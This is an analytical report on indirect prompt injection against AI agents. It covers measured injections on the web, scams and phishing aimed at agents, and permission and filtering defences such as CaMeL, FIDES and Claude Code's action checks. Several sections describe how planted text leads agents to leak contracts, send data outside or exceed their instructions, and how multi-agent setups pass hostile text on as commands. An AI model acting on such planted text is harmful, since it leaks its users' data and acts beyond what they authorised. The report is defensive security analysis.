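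Most of those who found these flaws also sell security products. Varonis ends its account of CoSnitch by offering a demonstration of its software, after warning that most monitoring tools miss this kind of access. The company describes a flaw in the personal version of Copilot as one that "exfiltrates data from enterprises". That can happen if employees connect work accounts to it, but a hurried reader would misunderstand who was at risk. Varonis also says that the planted memory persists "forever", though the user can delete it. These choices make the flaw sound worse than it was, but it was real, and Microsoft patched it.

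Commercial interest also affects which flaws get published. A security company gets more attention for finding a flaw in a famous assistant than in an obscure one, and has little reason to write about products it failed to break. Three of the six cases in the table involve Anthropic, but this doesn't mean its products are less secure. They are popular targets, and a company that publishes advisories will appear in more case reports than one that fixes flaws silently.

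Vendors have an incentive to keep quiet about flaws in their agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three companies paid researchers for finding such flaws but didn't tell the public about them. A vendor that repairs its own servers may see no need for an announcement, since customers have nothing to install. But a firm whose assistant handled sensitive mail before the repair might want to check its records, and it won't know to do so unless it learns of the flaw.

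## What has been observed outside the laboratory

Researchers found the flaws in real products, and for most of them nobody has shown that criminals found them first. The evidence that people other than researchers attempt such attacks comes mainly from scans of public web pages, security companies' detection data and criminal forums. A reported "attack" may be an attempt, in which someone planted hostile text; a hijack, in which an agent followed that text; or a confirmed loss, in which money or data is known to have been taken. Most of the public evidence concerns attempts.

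### Injected instructions on web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so the researchers grouped similar matches and checked them by hand. Of 27,860 matches in the archive, 12,075 were real injections. They appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million, on 285 of the archive's 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

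The researchers added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. They sorted the injections by purpose. Some had more than one purpose, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
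| Protecting personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Only 13 of the archive's 15,000 injections were attempts to steal information. Nine of those asked only for the developer's instructions to the model, and four asked for other secrets. Site operators had put about 81% of the archive's injections on their own sites, while visitors' comments accounted for about 2%. Much of this activity therefore looks like a dispute between publishers and the companies whose software copies their pages.

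Google also scanned Common Crawl for known injection patterns, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each suspicious passage, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to win recommendations for a business, attempts to keep AI agents away, and requests to add useful context to a summary. A few injections aimed to steal data, but they were crude, and the example Google gave was a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

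Google found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no page counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's scan with one by the security company Forcepoint. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought similar wording across several sites pointed to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found repeated wording, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections they found, but they say their data doesn't show coordination. Site owners copying a popular text from one another would also produce this repetition.

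These scans give a minimum count of the web pages that carry instructions aimed at AI systems. A search for known English phrases misses other languages, disguised text and instructions inside images. It can also miss hostile sites that show their instructions only to AI agents. The scans probably undercount attempted theft the most, since a thief has more reason to hide than a publisher who wants AI companies to stay away. Web archives contain no private email, so the scans don't cover what strangers send to a small firm's assistant.

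### Whether the planted text works

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey such text by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections they had found, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs (about 1.6%), with a rate of 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

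When the models received the page exactly as the server sent it, they followed the injection in 0.2% of runs. Part of this apparent resistance came from failed runs. About a quarter of the runs ended in an error, often because the page was too long for the model.

The commercial models' 0.6% is close to the lowest rate in the Gray Swan competition, but the two rates measure different things. An attack in this test could count as successful if the model wrote random numbers instead of a summary, while entrants in the competition had to cause a specific harmful action and usually conceal it. The test does show that crude text sometimes works even when it wasn't written for a particular model.

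### Scams aimed at agents

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes live web pages with instructions meant to make AI agents buy running shoes, make a donation, send $5,000 or delete a database. One scam advertisement contained hidden text meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an AI ad reviewer in actual use.

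Unit 42 rates severity by the damage a command could do if an agent followed it, so a hidden command to delete a database counts as "critical" even if no agent would obey it. Google found similar destructive commands and considered the example it examined unlikely to work. That assessment is compatible with Unit 42's rating, which does not measure the chance of success.

In July, Zscaler, another security company, described two campaigns aimed at agents. The attackers tried to raise their sites in search results so that agents would find them. According to SC Media, Zscaler linked one campaign to a GitHub account with ten repositories tied to malicious sites. These sites were set up to collect small payments for things such as settling a supposed copyright dispute. The other campaign, which SC Media calls unsuccessful, impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings.

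Zscaler wrote that the sites were "attempting" to manipulate agents. Yet the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated. Anyone counting losses from such entries could easily include attempts by mistake.

### What Check Point counted

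A web scan can find hostile text that no agent ever reads. Detection data is closer to actual use because it covers text that customers' AI systems received. The security company Check Point advertises a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections over three months in the headline of its web page *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*.

In Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), the median monthly detection rate for long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May, approaching 1% in May, while the rate for short ones stayed broadly stable. Check Point says the rise is "consistent with" more indirect injection, because long inputs are more typical of attacks through documents, web pages and tool outputs. The inference is reasonable, but the company did not count indirect injections directly.

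False alarms probably can't explain the whole increase. If the detection rate was close to 1% in May after a fivefold rise, it was about 0.2% in March, so false alarms can't have exceeded 0.2% then. If they stayed at that level, they would account for at most a fifth of the May detections. But the false-alarm rate may have risen. Check Point says that prompts came to include large blocks of outside text as firms adopted agents, and a detector might wrongly flag that text more often than ordinary questions. A change in the detector or in the mix of customers could also affect the detection rate.

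A detection also doesn't show what the agent would have done with the text. The data leaves out every attack the detector missed and may include customers testing their own defences. Firms that buy this protection may differ from those that don't, for example by being larger or more attractive to attackers.

### Criminal tools and phishing

Criminals have started to sell tools for indirect injection. In July, *Notes from Underground*, by the email security company Proofpoint, reported advertisements for these tools on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain instructions for AI agents. Proofpoint called the methods experimental and had not yet seen criminals use them regularly or on a large scale.

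An advertisement doesn't prove that the product works, and Proofpoint itself doubted that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the PDFs as the seller intended. According to Check Point Research, an earlier market for chatbots built specifically for crime grew and then shrank as buyers found them technically weak. Proofpoint also suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

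Some attackers now try to deceive both the human reader and the AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could get an AI assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. If the small firm's assistant followed that text, the owner would find the attacker's email near the top of the morning summary, apparently endorsed by the assistant. The assistant would not need to be able to access files or send anything, because the owner would do the damage by opening the attachment. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

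In May, Check Point Research noted phishing campaigns with invisible text meant to get past AI email filters. Adding such text takes a phisher almost no effort, and the email may still fool a person if the AI ignores the hidden text. Such attempts could therefore become common even if they rarely work.

Legitimate businesses use similar methods. Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of links that offered to summarise a page with AI but also contained an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These companies wanted more favourable recommendations, not private data, but users had not agreed to this change to their assistant's memory.

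### Confirmed victims

The clearest cases with victims involve agents or AI tools, but not an outsider using text to hijack someone else's agent. Check Point Research reports that a single operator used commercial AI to compromise nine Mexican government agencies, running more than 5,000 automated commands. The operator had put a jailbreak in a file that the coding agent read at the start of every session. The agent's safeguards failed, but this was a direct jailbreak because the attacker was the agent's own user.

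In another campaign, ClawHavoc, attackers placed 44 malicious add-ons in a store for OpenClaw agents. People or agents downloaded them more than 12,500 times, and each download installed a program that steals passwords and other credentials. Download counts can overstate the number of victims, since one person may download a file twice and researchers download malware to study it. The theft itself relied on ordinary malware. Megalodon, a May 2026 campaign that hit more than 5,500 code repositories in an afternoon, also used ordinary malware, which installed itself in Claude Code and other coding tools so that it would survive a restart.

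Coding agents can also run malware because of something they read. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, reported an attack in October that used a file of instructions for agents. This would be a hijack in the sense used here, but whether anyone suffered a loss depends on whose computers the agents were running on, because researchers often hijack agents on machines they have set up for the purpose.

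Thefts by indirect injection might be missing from the public record because they are hard to notice. Lee and colleagues found that agents often don't mention a successful attack in their final answers, and Varonis said the requests in its Copilot attack looked like normal activity. The owner of the small firm might learn of a stolen contract only when a competitor undercut its prices, and might never connect the two events. A web scan would find the hostile page but not the theft, and a security company would see the theft only if the firm were its customer and its detector worked.

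The lack of reported losses is stronger evidence against large-scale payment fraud than against data theft. A fraudulent payment appears on a bank statement, so victims would probably have started to complain if agents were losing large sums. Copying a document leaves the original in place, so its owner has much less reason to check for a theft.

### Exposure at scale

A rough calculation suggests that the injections already on the web are unlikely to make an agent that finds them by chance leak data. If agents opened a billion pages resembling those in Common Crawl, about 8,000 would contain an injection. If models followed 0.6% of these, as the commercial models did when summarising, they would comply about 48 times, mostly by writing nonsense. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections sought data, so a model would comply with a request for data about once in every 25 billion pages. The rate would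 be lower still if agents mostly visit popular sites, which have fewer injections than obscure ones.

This assumes that agents meet hostile pages at random, but Zscaler's campaigns tried to attract them through search results. For a page that many agents read, the expected number of thefts is

*N* × *s* × *p*

where *N* is the number of agents that read the page, *s* is the share that hold private data and have a way to send it out, and *p* is the chance that such an agent completes the theft. The following values are all illustrative. If 100,000 agents read the page, 10% of them have something to steal and a way to send it, and 0.5% of those complete the theft, the attacker can expect

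100,000 × 0.10 × 0.005 = 50 thefts.

The 0.5% figure matches the lowest success rate per attempt in the Gray Swan competition, where entrants knew the agent's exact task. An attacker writing one page for unknown agents would probably succeed less often. At a rate of 0.05%, the page would still lead to five thefts, although the owner of each vulnerable agent would face a risk of only 1 in 2,000.

The successes would probably cluster, so instead of 50 thefts from every page, an attacker might get none from 19 pages and 1,000 from the twentieth. Wide exposure is also risky for the attacker, because if just one owner notices and reports the page, a developer can start blocking it for everyone.

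## What permission design prevents and what it costs

Training a model to resist planted text makes each attempted theft less likely to succeed. Developers can also prevent thefts by limiting what the agent can access and do. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits, so they still hold after an attacker has hijacked the model. They also stop the agent from doing some things its owner wants.

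### Access for one task

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. For the small firm's assistant, that would mean blocking its access to the contracts folder until the owner asks for something involving contracts.

Developers can apply the same principle to each tool. For example, a standard file-search command can also run programs on the files it finds, so *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving the agent a search tool that only searches.

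OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends replacing permanent passwords with short-lived credentials that each work for a single task and resource. An attacker who steals one can do little with it before it expires. If something goes wrong, the company has to both stop the agent and revoke its credentials, because stopping the agent may leave another service holding a valid credential, and revoking the credential doesn't stop work already under way.

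A list of permitted tools can still allow too much. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and renews it so that work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract.

Google proposed in 2025 that general-purpose agents should adjust their permissions to each request. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, doubted that this would work well, because the only method he could think of was to have more AI choose the permissions, and a prompt injection could influence that AI too. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a design that addresses this problem. A model that reads only what the user typed turns the request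 into a list of files, websites and rights. A program then discards any file or site that doesn't appear word for word in the request. A stranger's email can't add to the list, but the user has to name files and sites exactly, which a request like "Send the client their contract" doesn't do.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the agent's command line could use the network only to download images and certain datasets, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI also switched off the agent's memory so that attackers couldn't extract data from it.

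Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that someone has to configure each new capability, and that anything needing the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Each exception could also leak data. For example, Claude Code could reveal passwords through the pre-approved Hugging Face site.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, turns Willison's three conditions for data theft into a limit on each session. An agent should have no more than two of these properties:

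- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's condition about outward communication because it also covers actions such as deleting an inbox. An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without approval from a person or some other reliable check.

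The firm's assistant has all three. Meta discusses a nearly identical email agent and suggests a way to remove each. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), work in a test environment without real data (removing B), or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (removing C). Only removing C is likely to be practical for the firm.

An agent can also switch between combinations during a session. For example, it could research a topic on the open web and then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. This loss must be permanent because a hostile page may still be in the agent's context when it reads the private data. The agent could still give its owner a misleading answer, which Meta counts among the less serious outcomes that the rule doesn't prevent.

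The rule is easy to apply because a developer can check it against a list of tools. But it depends only on whether an agent can send messages at all, so it applies equally to messages the owner asked for and messages caused by a stranger's text.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six agent designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

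| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in a tool output |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and another component combines the answers | Get its own document misclassified |
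| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text | Falsify what the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query or action | Influence that first query or action |

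Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the prompt itself, which a user may have copied from a website without noticing.

A fixed plan can protect less than it appears to. Suppose an assistant that tidies up a computer has committed to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that planted text could still get it to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive.

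They expect fixed plans to suit most of an email assistant's work, because the choice of actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. But one of their sample requests is to reply to an email with the information its sender wants. The plan for that request is to read the email, search the inbox and send a reply. An attacker who wrote the email could use those same steps to steal private data, so a design that protects the plan also has to control which data goes where.

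### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, adds this control to the code-then-execute pattern. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the weakness CaMeL addresses in the Dual LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023. For example, a user might ask an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads them. But the quarantined model reads them and may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, in which case the assistant follows its plan and sends the document to the attacker.

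A simpler request is to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles it in five steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable, which the privileged model can't read.
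3. The program passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and has to return an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to the address, called capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that these record where a value came from and who may read it. This address came from an email, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter passes the proposed call and its tags to a policy, which is an ordinary function that allows or denies the call. If the address is one the user already trusts, CaMeL sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user.

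The program can contain branches, such as one reply if a client accepts an offer and another if the client declines. Planted text may affect which branch the program takes but can't add a new one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this "branch steering" and don't count it as a hijack, because the user's request had already produced both branches.

Splitting the work between two models may also help privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the privileged model then never sees the email.

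### Labels and how they combine

CaMeL's tags are a form of information flow control, which labels data by trust and secrecy and blocks actions that would break rules about those labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out how such labels combine in FIDES, a Microsoft system.

The trust label is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds of data is untrusted. The secrecy label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", but a list of permitted readers is more useful. Someone may read a text derived from two documents only if they may read both documents. The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for combining two labels:

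T ⊔ U = U

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Combining data can therefore keep a label the same or make it more restrictive, but never less.

Suppose the firm's assistant uses these labels and reads all its material directly. The owner asks for a summary of new mail, and a stranger's email gets the assistant to open a client's contract. The contract is labeled as trusted, with the owner and the client as its permitted readers.

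| What the context contains | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The request and the stranger's email | Untrusted | Owner and stranger |
| The request, the email and the contract | Untrusted | Owner |

Only the owner appears on both lists of readers, {owner, stranger} and {owner, client}. When the assistant tries to send the contract to the stranger, the call breaks two rules, either of which would block the email. The first allows consequential actions only if everything that led to them is trusted, and the context is now untrusted. The second allows a message only if all its recipients are permitted readers, and the stranger isn't one. Neither rule depends on how the stranger worded the request, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker.

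The same rules would also stop the assistant from sending the contract to the client, because the client is no longer a permitted reader of anything in the context. The context stays untrusted until the session ends, so after one email from a stranger, the assistant can do little except read.

FIDES solves this by hiding data in a variable whenever the data would make the context's label more restrictive. The planning model receives only the variable's name, so the context remains trusted. The contract keeps its own label, and the assistant can still send it to the client.

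Sometimes the planning model needs information from an email to choose its next step. FIDES can query a quarantined model and restrict its answer to yes or no, or to an item from a short list. The label records this restriction, and a policy may then let the answer influence an action, because a single yes or no is very unlikely to carry an attacker's instructions. Costa and colleagues give the example of checking whether an email requests a meeting. If the answer is yes, the agent extracts the details and creates a calendar entry. A stranger could use this to put a false meeting in the calendar, but not to obtain a contract.

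### What the proofs cover

Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that secret data never flows directly to a place where an attacker could read it. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that the attacker can't alter the model, the tools or the user's messages. It doesn't cover what someone could infer from timing or from the order of the agent's tool calls. A stronger guarantee would cover those clues, but the researchers consider it too restrictive because it would forbid nearly any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

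*Noninterference* is a stronger guarantee. For trust labels, it means that untrusted inputs can't affect trusted outputs at all. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies a noninterference theorem to a planner like CaMeL's. In its example, planted text can't change the subject or body of an email. But the recipient's address comes from the untrusted text, so it stays labeled untrusted, and a policy still has to decide whether to allow the address.

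*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs for agents that use two models, one of them quarantined. Without tags, the quarantined model can copy private notes into a reply that the agent then sends. With tags in the style of CaMeL, the agent never sends that reply, whatever the quarantined model does. But an attacker who sees the refused requests, including their contents, can still learn about the notes. Seeing only which tool the system refused reveals nothing about them. A firm that logs blocked actions should therefore be careful about who can read the log.

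A guarantee for one agent doesn't extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They planted hostile text in a database of job applicants and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated the text as data, and their plans didn't change. But the agent in charge then put the summary in a message to the third agent, which sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, and its plan included emailing the applicants' details to an outside address.

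The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, every such hierarchy of agents has this weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool output.

### The cost in lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o. The table shows the average share of tasks completed without attacks across the benchmark's four simulated workplaces, and the number of injections that succeeded in a separate run with attacks.

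| Agent | Tasks completed | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, with policy checks | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 50.0% | 0 |

FIDES completes 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, which is the paper's headline figure. But its completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. About 24 of those points are lost before the checks block anything, largely because GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. Better models should reduce that loss. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

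The rest of the loss will be harder to avoid because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

The researchers used one fixed attack, and they labelled as untrusted every field in which the benchmark plants hostile text. Developers of real products don't know where attacks will come from. However, adapting the attack would help less here than against a trained model, because new wording doesn't change a label. The attacker would have to find data the developer had mislabelled.

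Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on professional tasks that a main agent divides among four others. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by another 0.85 for those two.

They also adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents. The average attack success rate per attempt was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successes were against two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so for that model the test could measure the drawbacks of protection but not show a benefit. The researchers note that stronger attacks might have given a different result. They ran CaMeL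 without any policies on data, so the figures don't reflect the thefts that policies would prevent or the legitimate messages they would block.

Designs like CaMeL also need more preparation and time. The planning model writes its program before seeing any results, so developers must describe in advance exactly what each tool returns. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL ran significantly slower than lightweight defences based on prompts or filters, and that its programs are usually longer than an ordinary tool call.

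Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to how earlier studies counted lost tasks. Those studies compared a protected agent that never asks for help with an unprotected agent that may do anything. Real products already ask the user before many actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, lets its agent read on its own but asks the user to approve most other tool calls. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals per task:

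TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals) ÷ (all tasks)

Earlier studies in effect compared TCR@0 for the protected agent with TCR@∞ for the unprotected one. If the user has to approve only the actions that the labels can't show to be safe, even basic information flow control reduces approvals in AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5, without reducing the number of tasks completed.

Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES. It gives the planning model the labels and policies so that the model can choose steps that need fewer approvals. Without any approvals, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole piece of text, so an email listing ten tasks requires one answer instead of ten. But if the email is hostile, vouching for it removes the protection against every instruction in it. Kolluri and colleagues count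 how often a person has to decide, and assume that the person decides correctly.

### Whether people read what they approve

Asking the user for approval is itself a permission control, since the agent can't act until the person agrees. It fails if the agent doesn't ask or the person doesn't pay attention.

In July 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that called for it, a figure the company considered an underestimate. The rate was 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100% for financial transactions and changes to permissions. OpenAI presents these good results only as evidence about the agent's own mistakes. The agent asks because OpenAI trained it to, and a hijacked agent might not ask. A firm that uses an agent for email would be safer if its mail program held every message the agent wrote until the owner released it.

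The evidence also suggests that users pay little attention to permission prompts. Anthropic first reported that people accepted 93% of the prompts in its coding agent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they are willing to refuse when they engage with what they read.

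Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own files, so real owners might well be more careful. But fatigue, not lower stakes, explains why the testers got worse during the session. If owners did no better than these testers, asking for approval would stop only about one theft in seven.

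Many people turn off some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt.

Several designers therefore want agents to ask less often. In the Google framework that Willison discusses, a policy engine might block purchases over $500, ask about those between $100 and $500, and allow smaller ones. It could also hold outgoing email only when the agent has just read something suspicious. Willison dislikes defences that add more AI, but he approves of the policy engine. Asking less often may not be enough, since more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The wording of the question could matter too. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer what will happen and where the data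 will go, not just the name of a familiar tool.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an email can carry private data in characters that don't appear on the screen, so even an attentive owner can miss it.

### What a sound design still lets through

A policy can be wrong. If the firm's list of trusted contacts includes an address that an attacker has taken over, the system will allow a contract to be sent there. CaMeL's developers call the work of writing and maintaining policies an important limitation, and they say their system doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still struggles with the access rules of Amazon's cloud service, so he is nervous about leaving such decisions to ordinary users. He hopes for good default policies and a clear interface.

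An agent can also follow every policy and still make a bad decision. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must change a bank password if there has been a suspicious transaction. In Costa and colleagues' test, the agent saw the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were hidden because they were untrusted. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the agent had read nothing untrusted, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

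Some tasks require the agent to take its next step from untrusted text. For example, the owner might say, "Do whatever the accountant's email asks." CaMeL can't make a new plan from what it reads. FIDES lets the planning model read the email, but the context then becomes untrusted and the agent is no longer allowed to take most consequential actions. PRUDENTIA can ask the owner to vouch for the email first. If the accountant's requests are predictable, the developer could also have a quarantined model choose from a short list of permitted jobs.

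Planted text can also put false content into an action that the owner did request. If the owner asks the assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, hostile text in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another email, but it can rewrite the schedule. Choi and colleagues planted false data that worked the same way against a dual-model design. Costa and colleagues reply that a stricter policy could require an action's content to be trusted too. The assistant then couldn't send a summary of a stranger's email, even if the owner asked it to.

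Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that general-purpose agents probably can't offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for particular jobs instead. The firm could have one assistant that summarises mail and can't send anything, and another that sends contracts to addresses already on file and never reads mail. When a client wrote to ask for their contract, the owner would have to read the summary and pass the request on. This small chore may be acceptable for a firm with a few dozen clients, but a company that receives thousands of such requests a day would want an agent to do it.

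## What filters on incoming text and outgoing actions catch

A company with thousands of such requests can instead let one agent do the whole job and filter what passes through it. An injection classifier inspects tool outputs before the model acts on them, an action check inspects each tool call the model proposes, and other filters inspect data leaving the system. Unlike a limit on permissions, a filter tries to stop only the harmful cases, so it can miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

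### Screening what the agent reads

Anthropic's injection classifier, or probe, scans files, web pages, command results and responses from outside tools for text that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. In the browser, Anthropic also looks for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. According to Anthropic's post on auto mode, the probe in Claude Code leaves suspicious content in place but adds a warning for the agent to distrust it and return to what the user asked for.

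A false alarm does little harm when the agent still has the page and only reads it more warily. It does more harm when the detector withholds text or stops the task. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this on AgentDojo with no attacks present. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 57.6% of the tasks without a defence, but only 33–40% with any of three ready-made detectors.

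False alarms matter a lot because hostile text is rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages per million. A detector that caught all eight but wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. The ratio would be better for an inbox that attackers target, but a developer has to choose one setting for all users.

Filters are most likely to miss an attack that looks like ordinary business. The staffing email that OpenAI published, which falsely claimed authorization, worked in half of the company's tests with one particular user request. OpenAI says filters on incoming text don't usually catch attacks this well developed.

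### Checking what the agent does

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the current project without approval. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents, need approval from a separate model. That model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the tool outputs and the agent's explanations. An attacker's text in a tool output therefore can't reach the model directly, and a hijacked agent can't use its explanations to influence the decision.

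The check applies more than twenty rules against actions such as mass deletion, searching for passwords and sending internal data outside. The rules have a few exceptions, and the check also takes into account whether the user authorised the action. By default it trusts only the code repository the user is working in, so a company has to list any other trusted servers and services.

Each call gets a quick yes-or-no verdict that errs towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the call again and reasons about it first. Anthropic reported the error rates with and without this review:

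| Test set | Error | Quick verdict only | With the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Harmful call allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Harmful call allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The review removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through three times as many attempts to send data out. Anthropic accepts this because false alarms would interrupt long tasks. At these rates, an agent making 250 harmless calls would face about 21 false blocks with the quick verdict alone, and one with the review. A single block usually leads to just one retry, since the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. But after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user.

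Sub-agents need extra checks because they take their instructions from the main agent, so the usual check would treat a hostile task as a request from the user. Claude Code therefore also checks each task when the main agent delegates it, and reviews what the sub-agent did before passing back its results.

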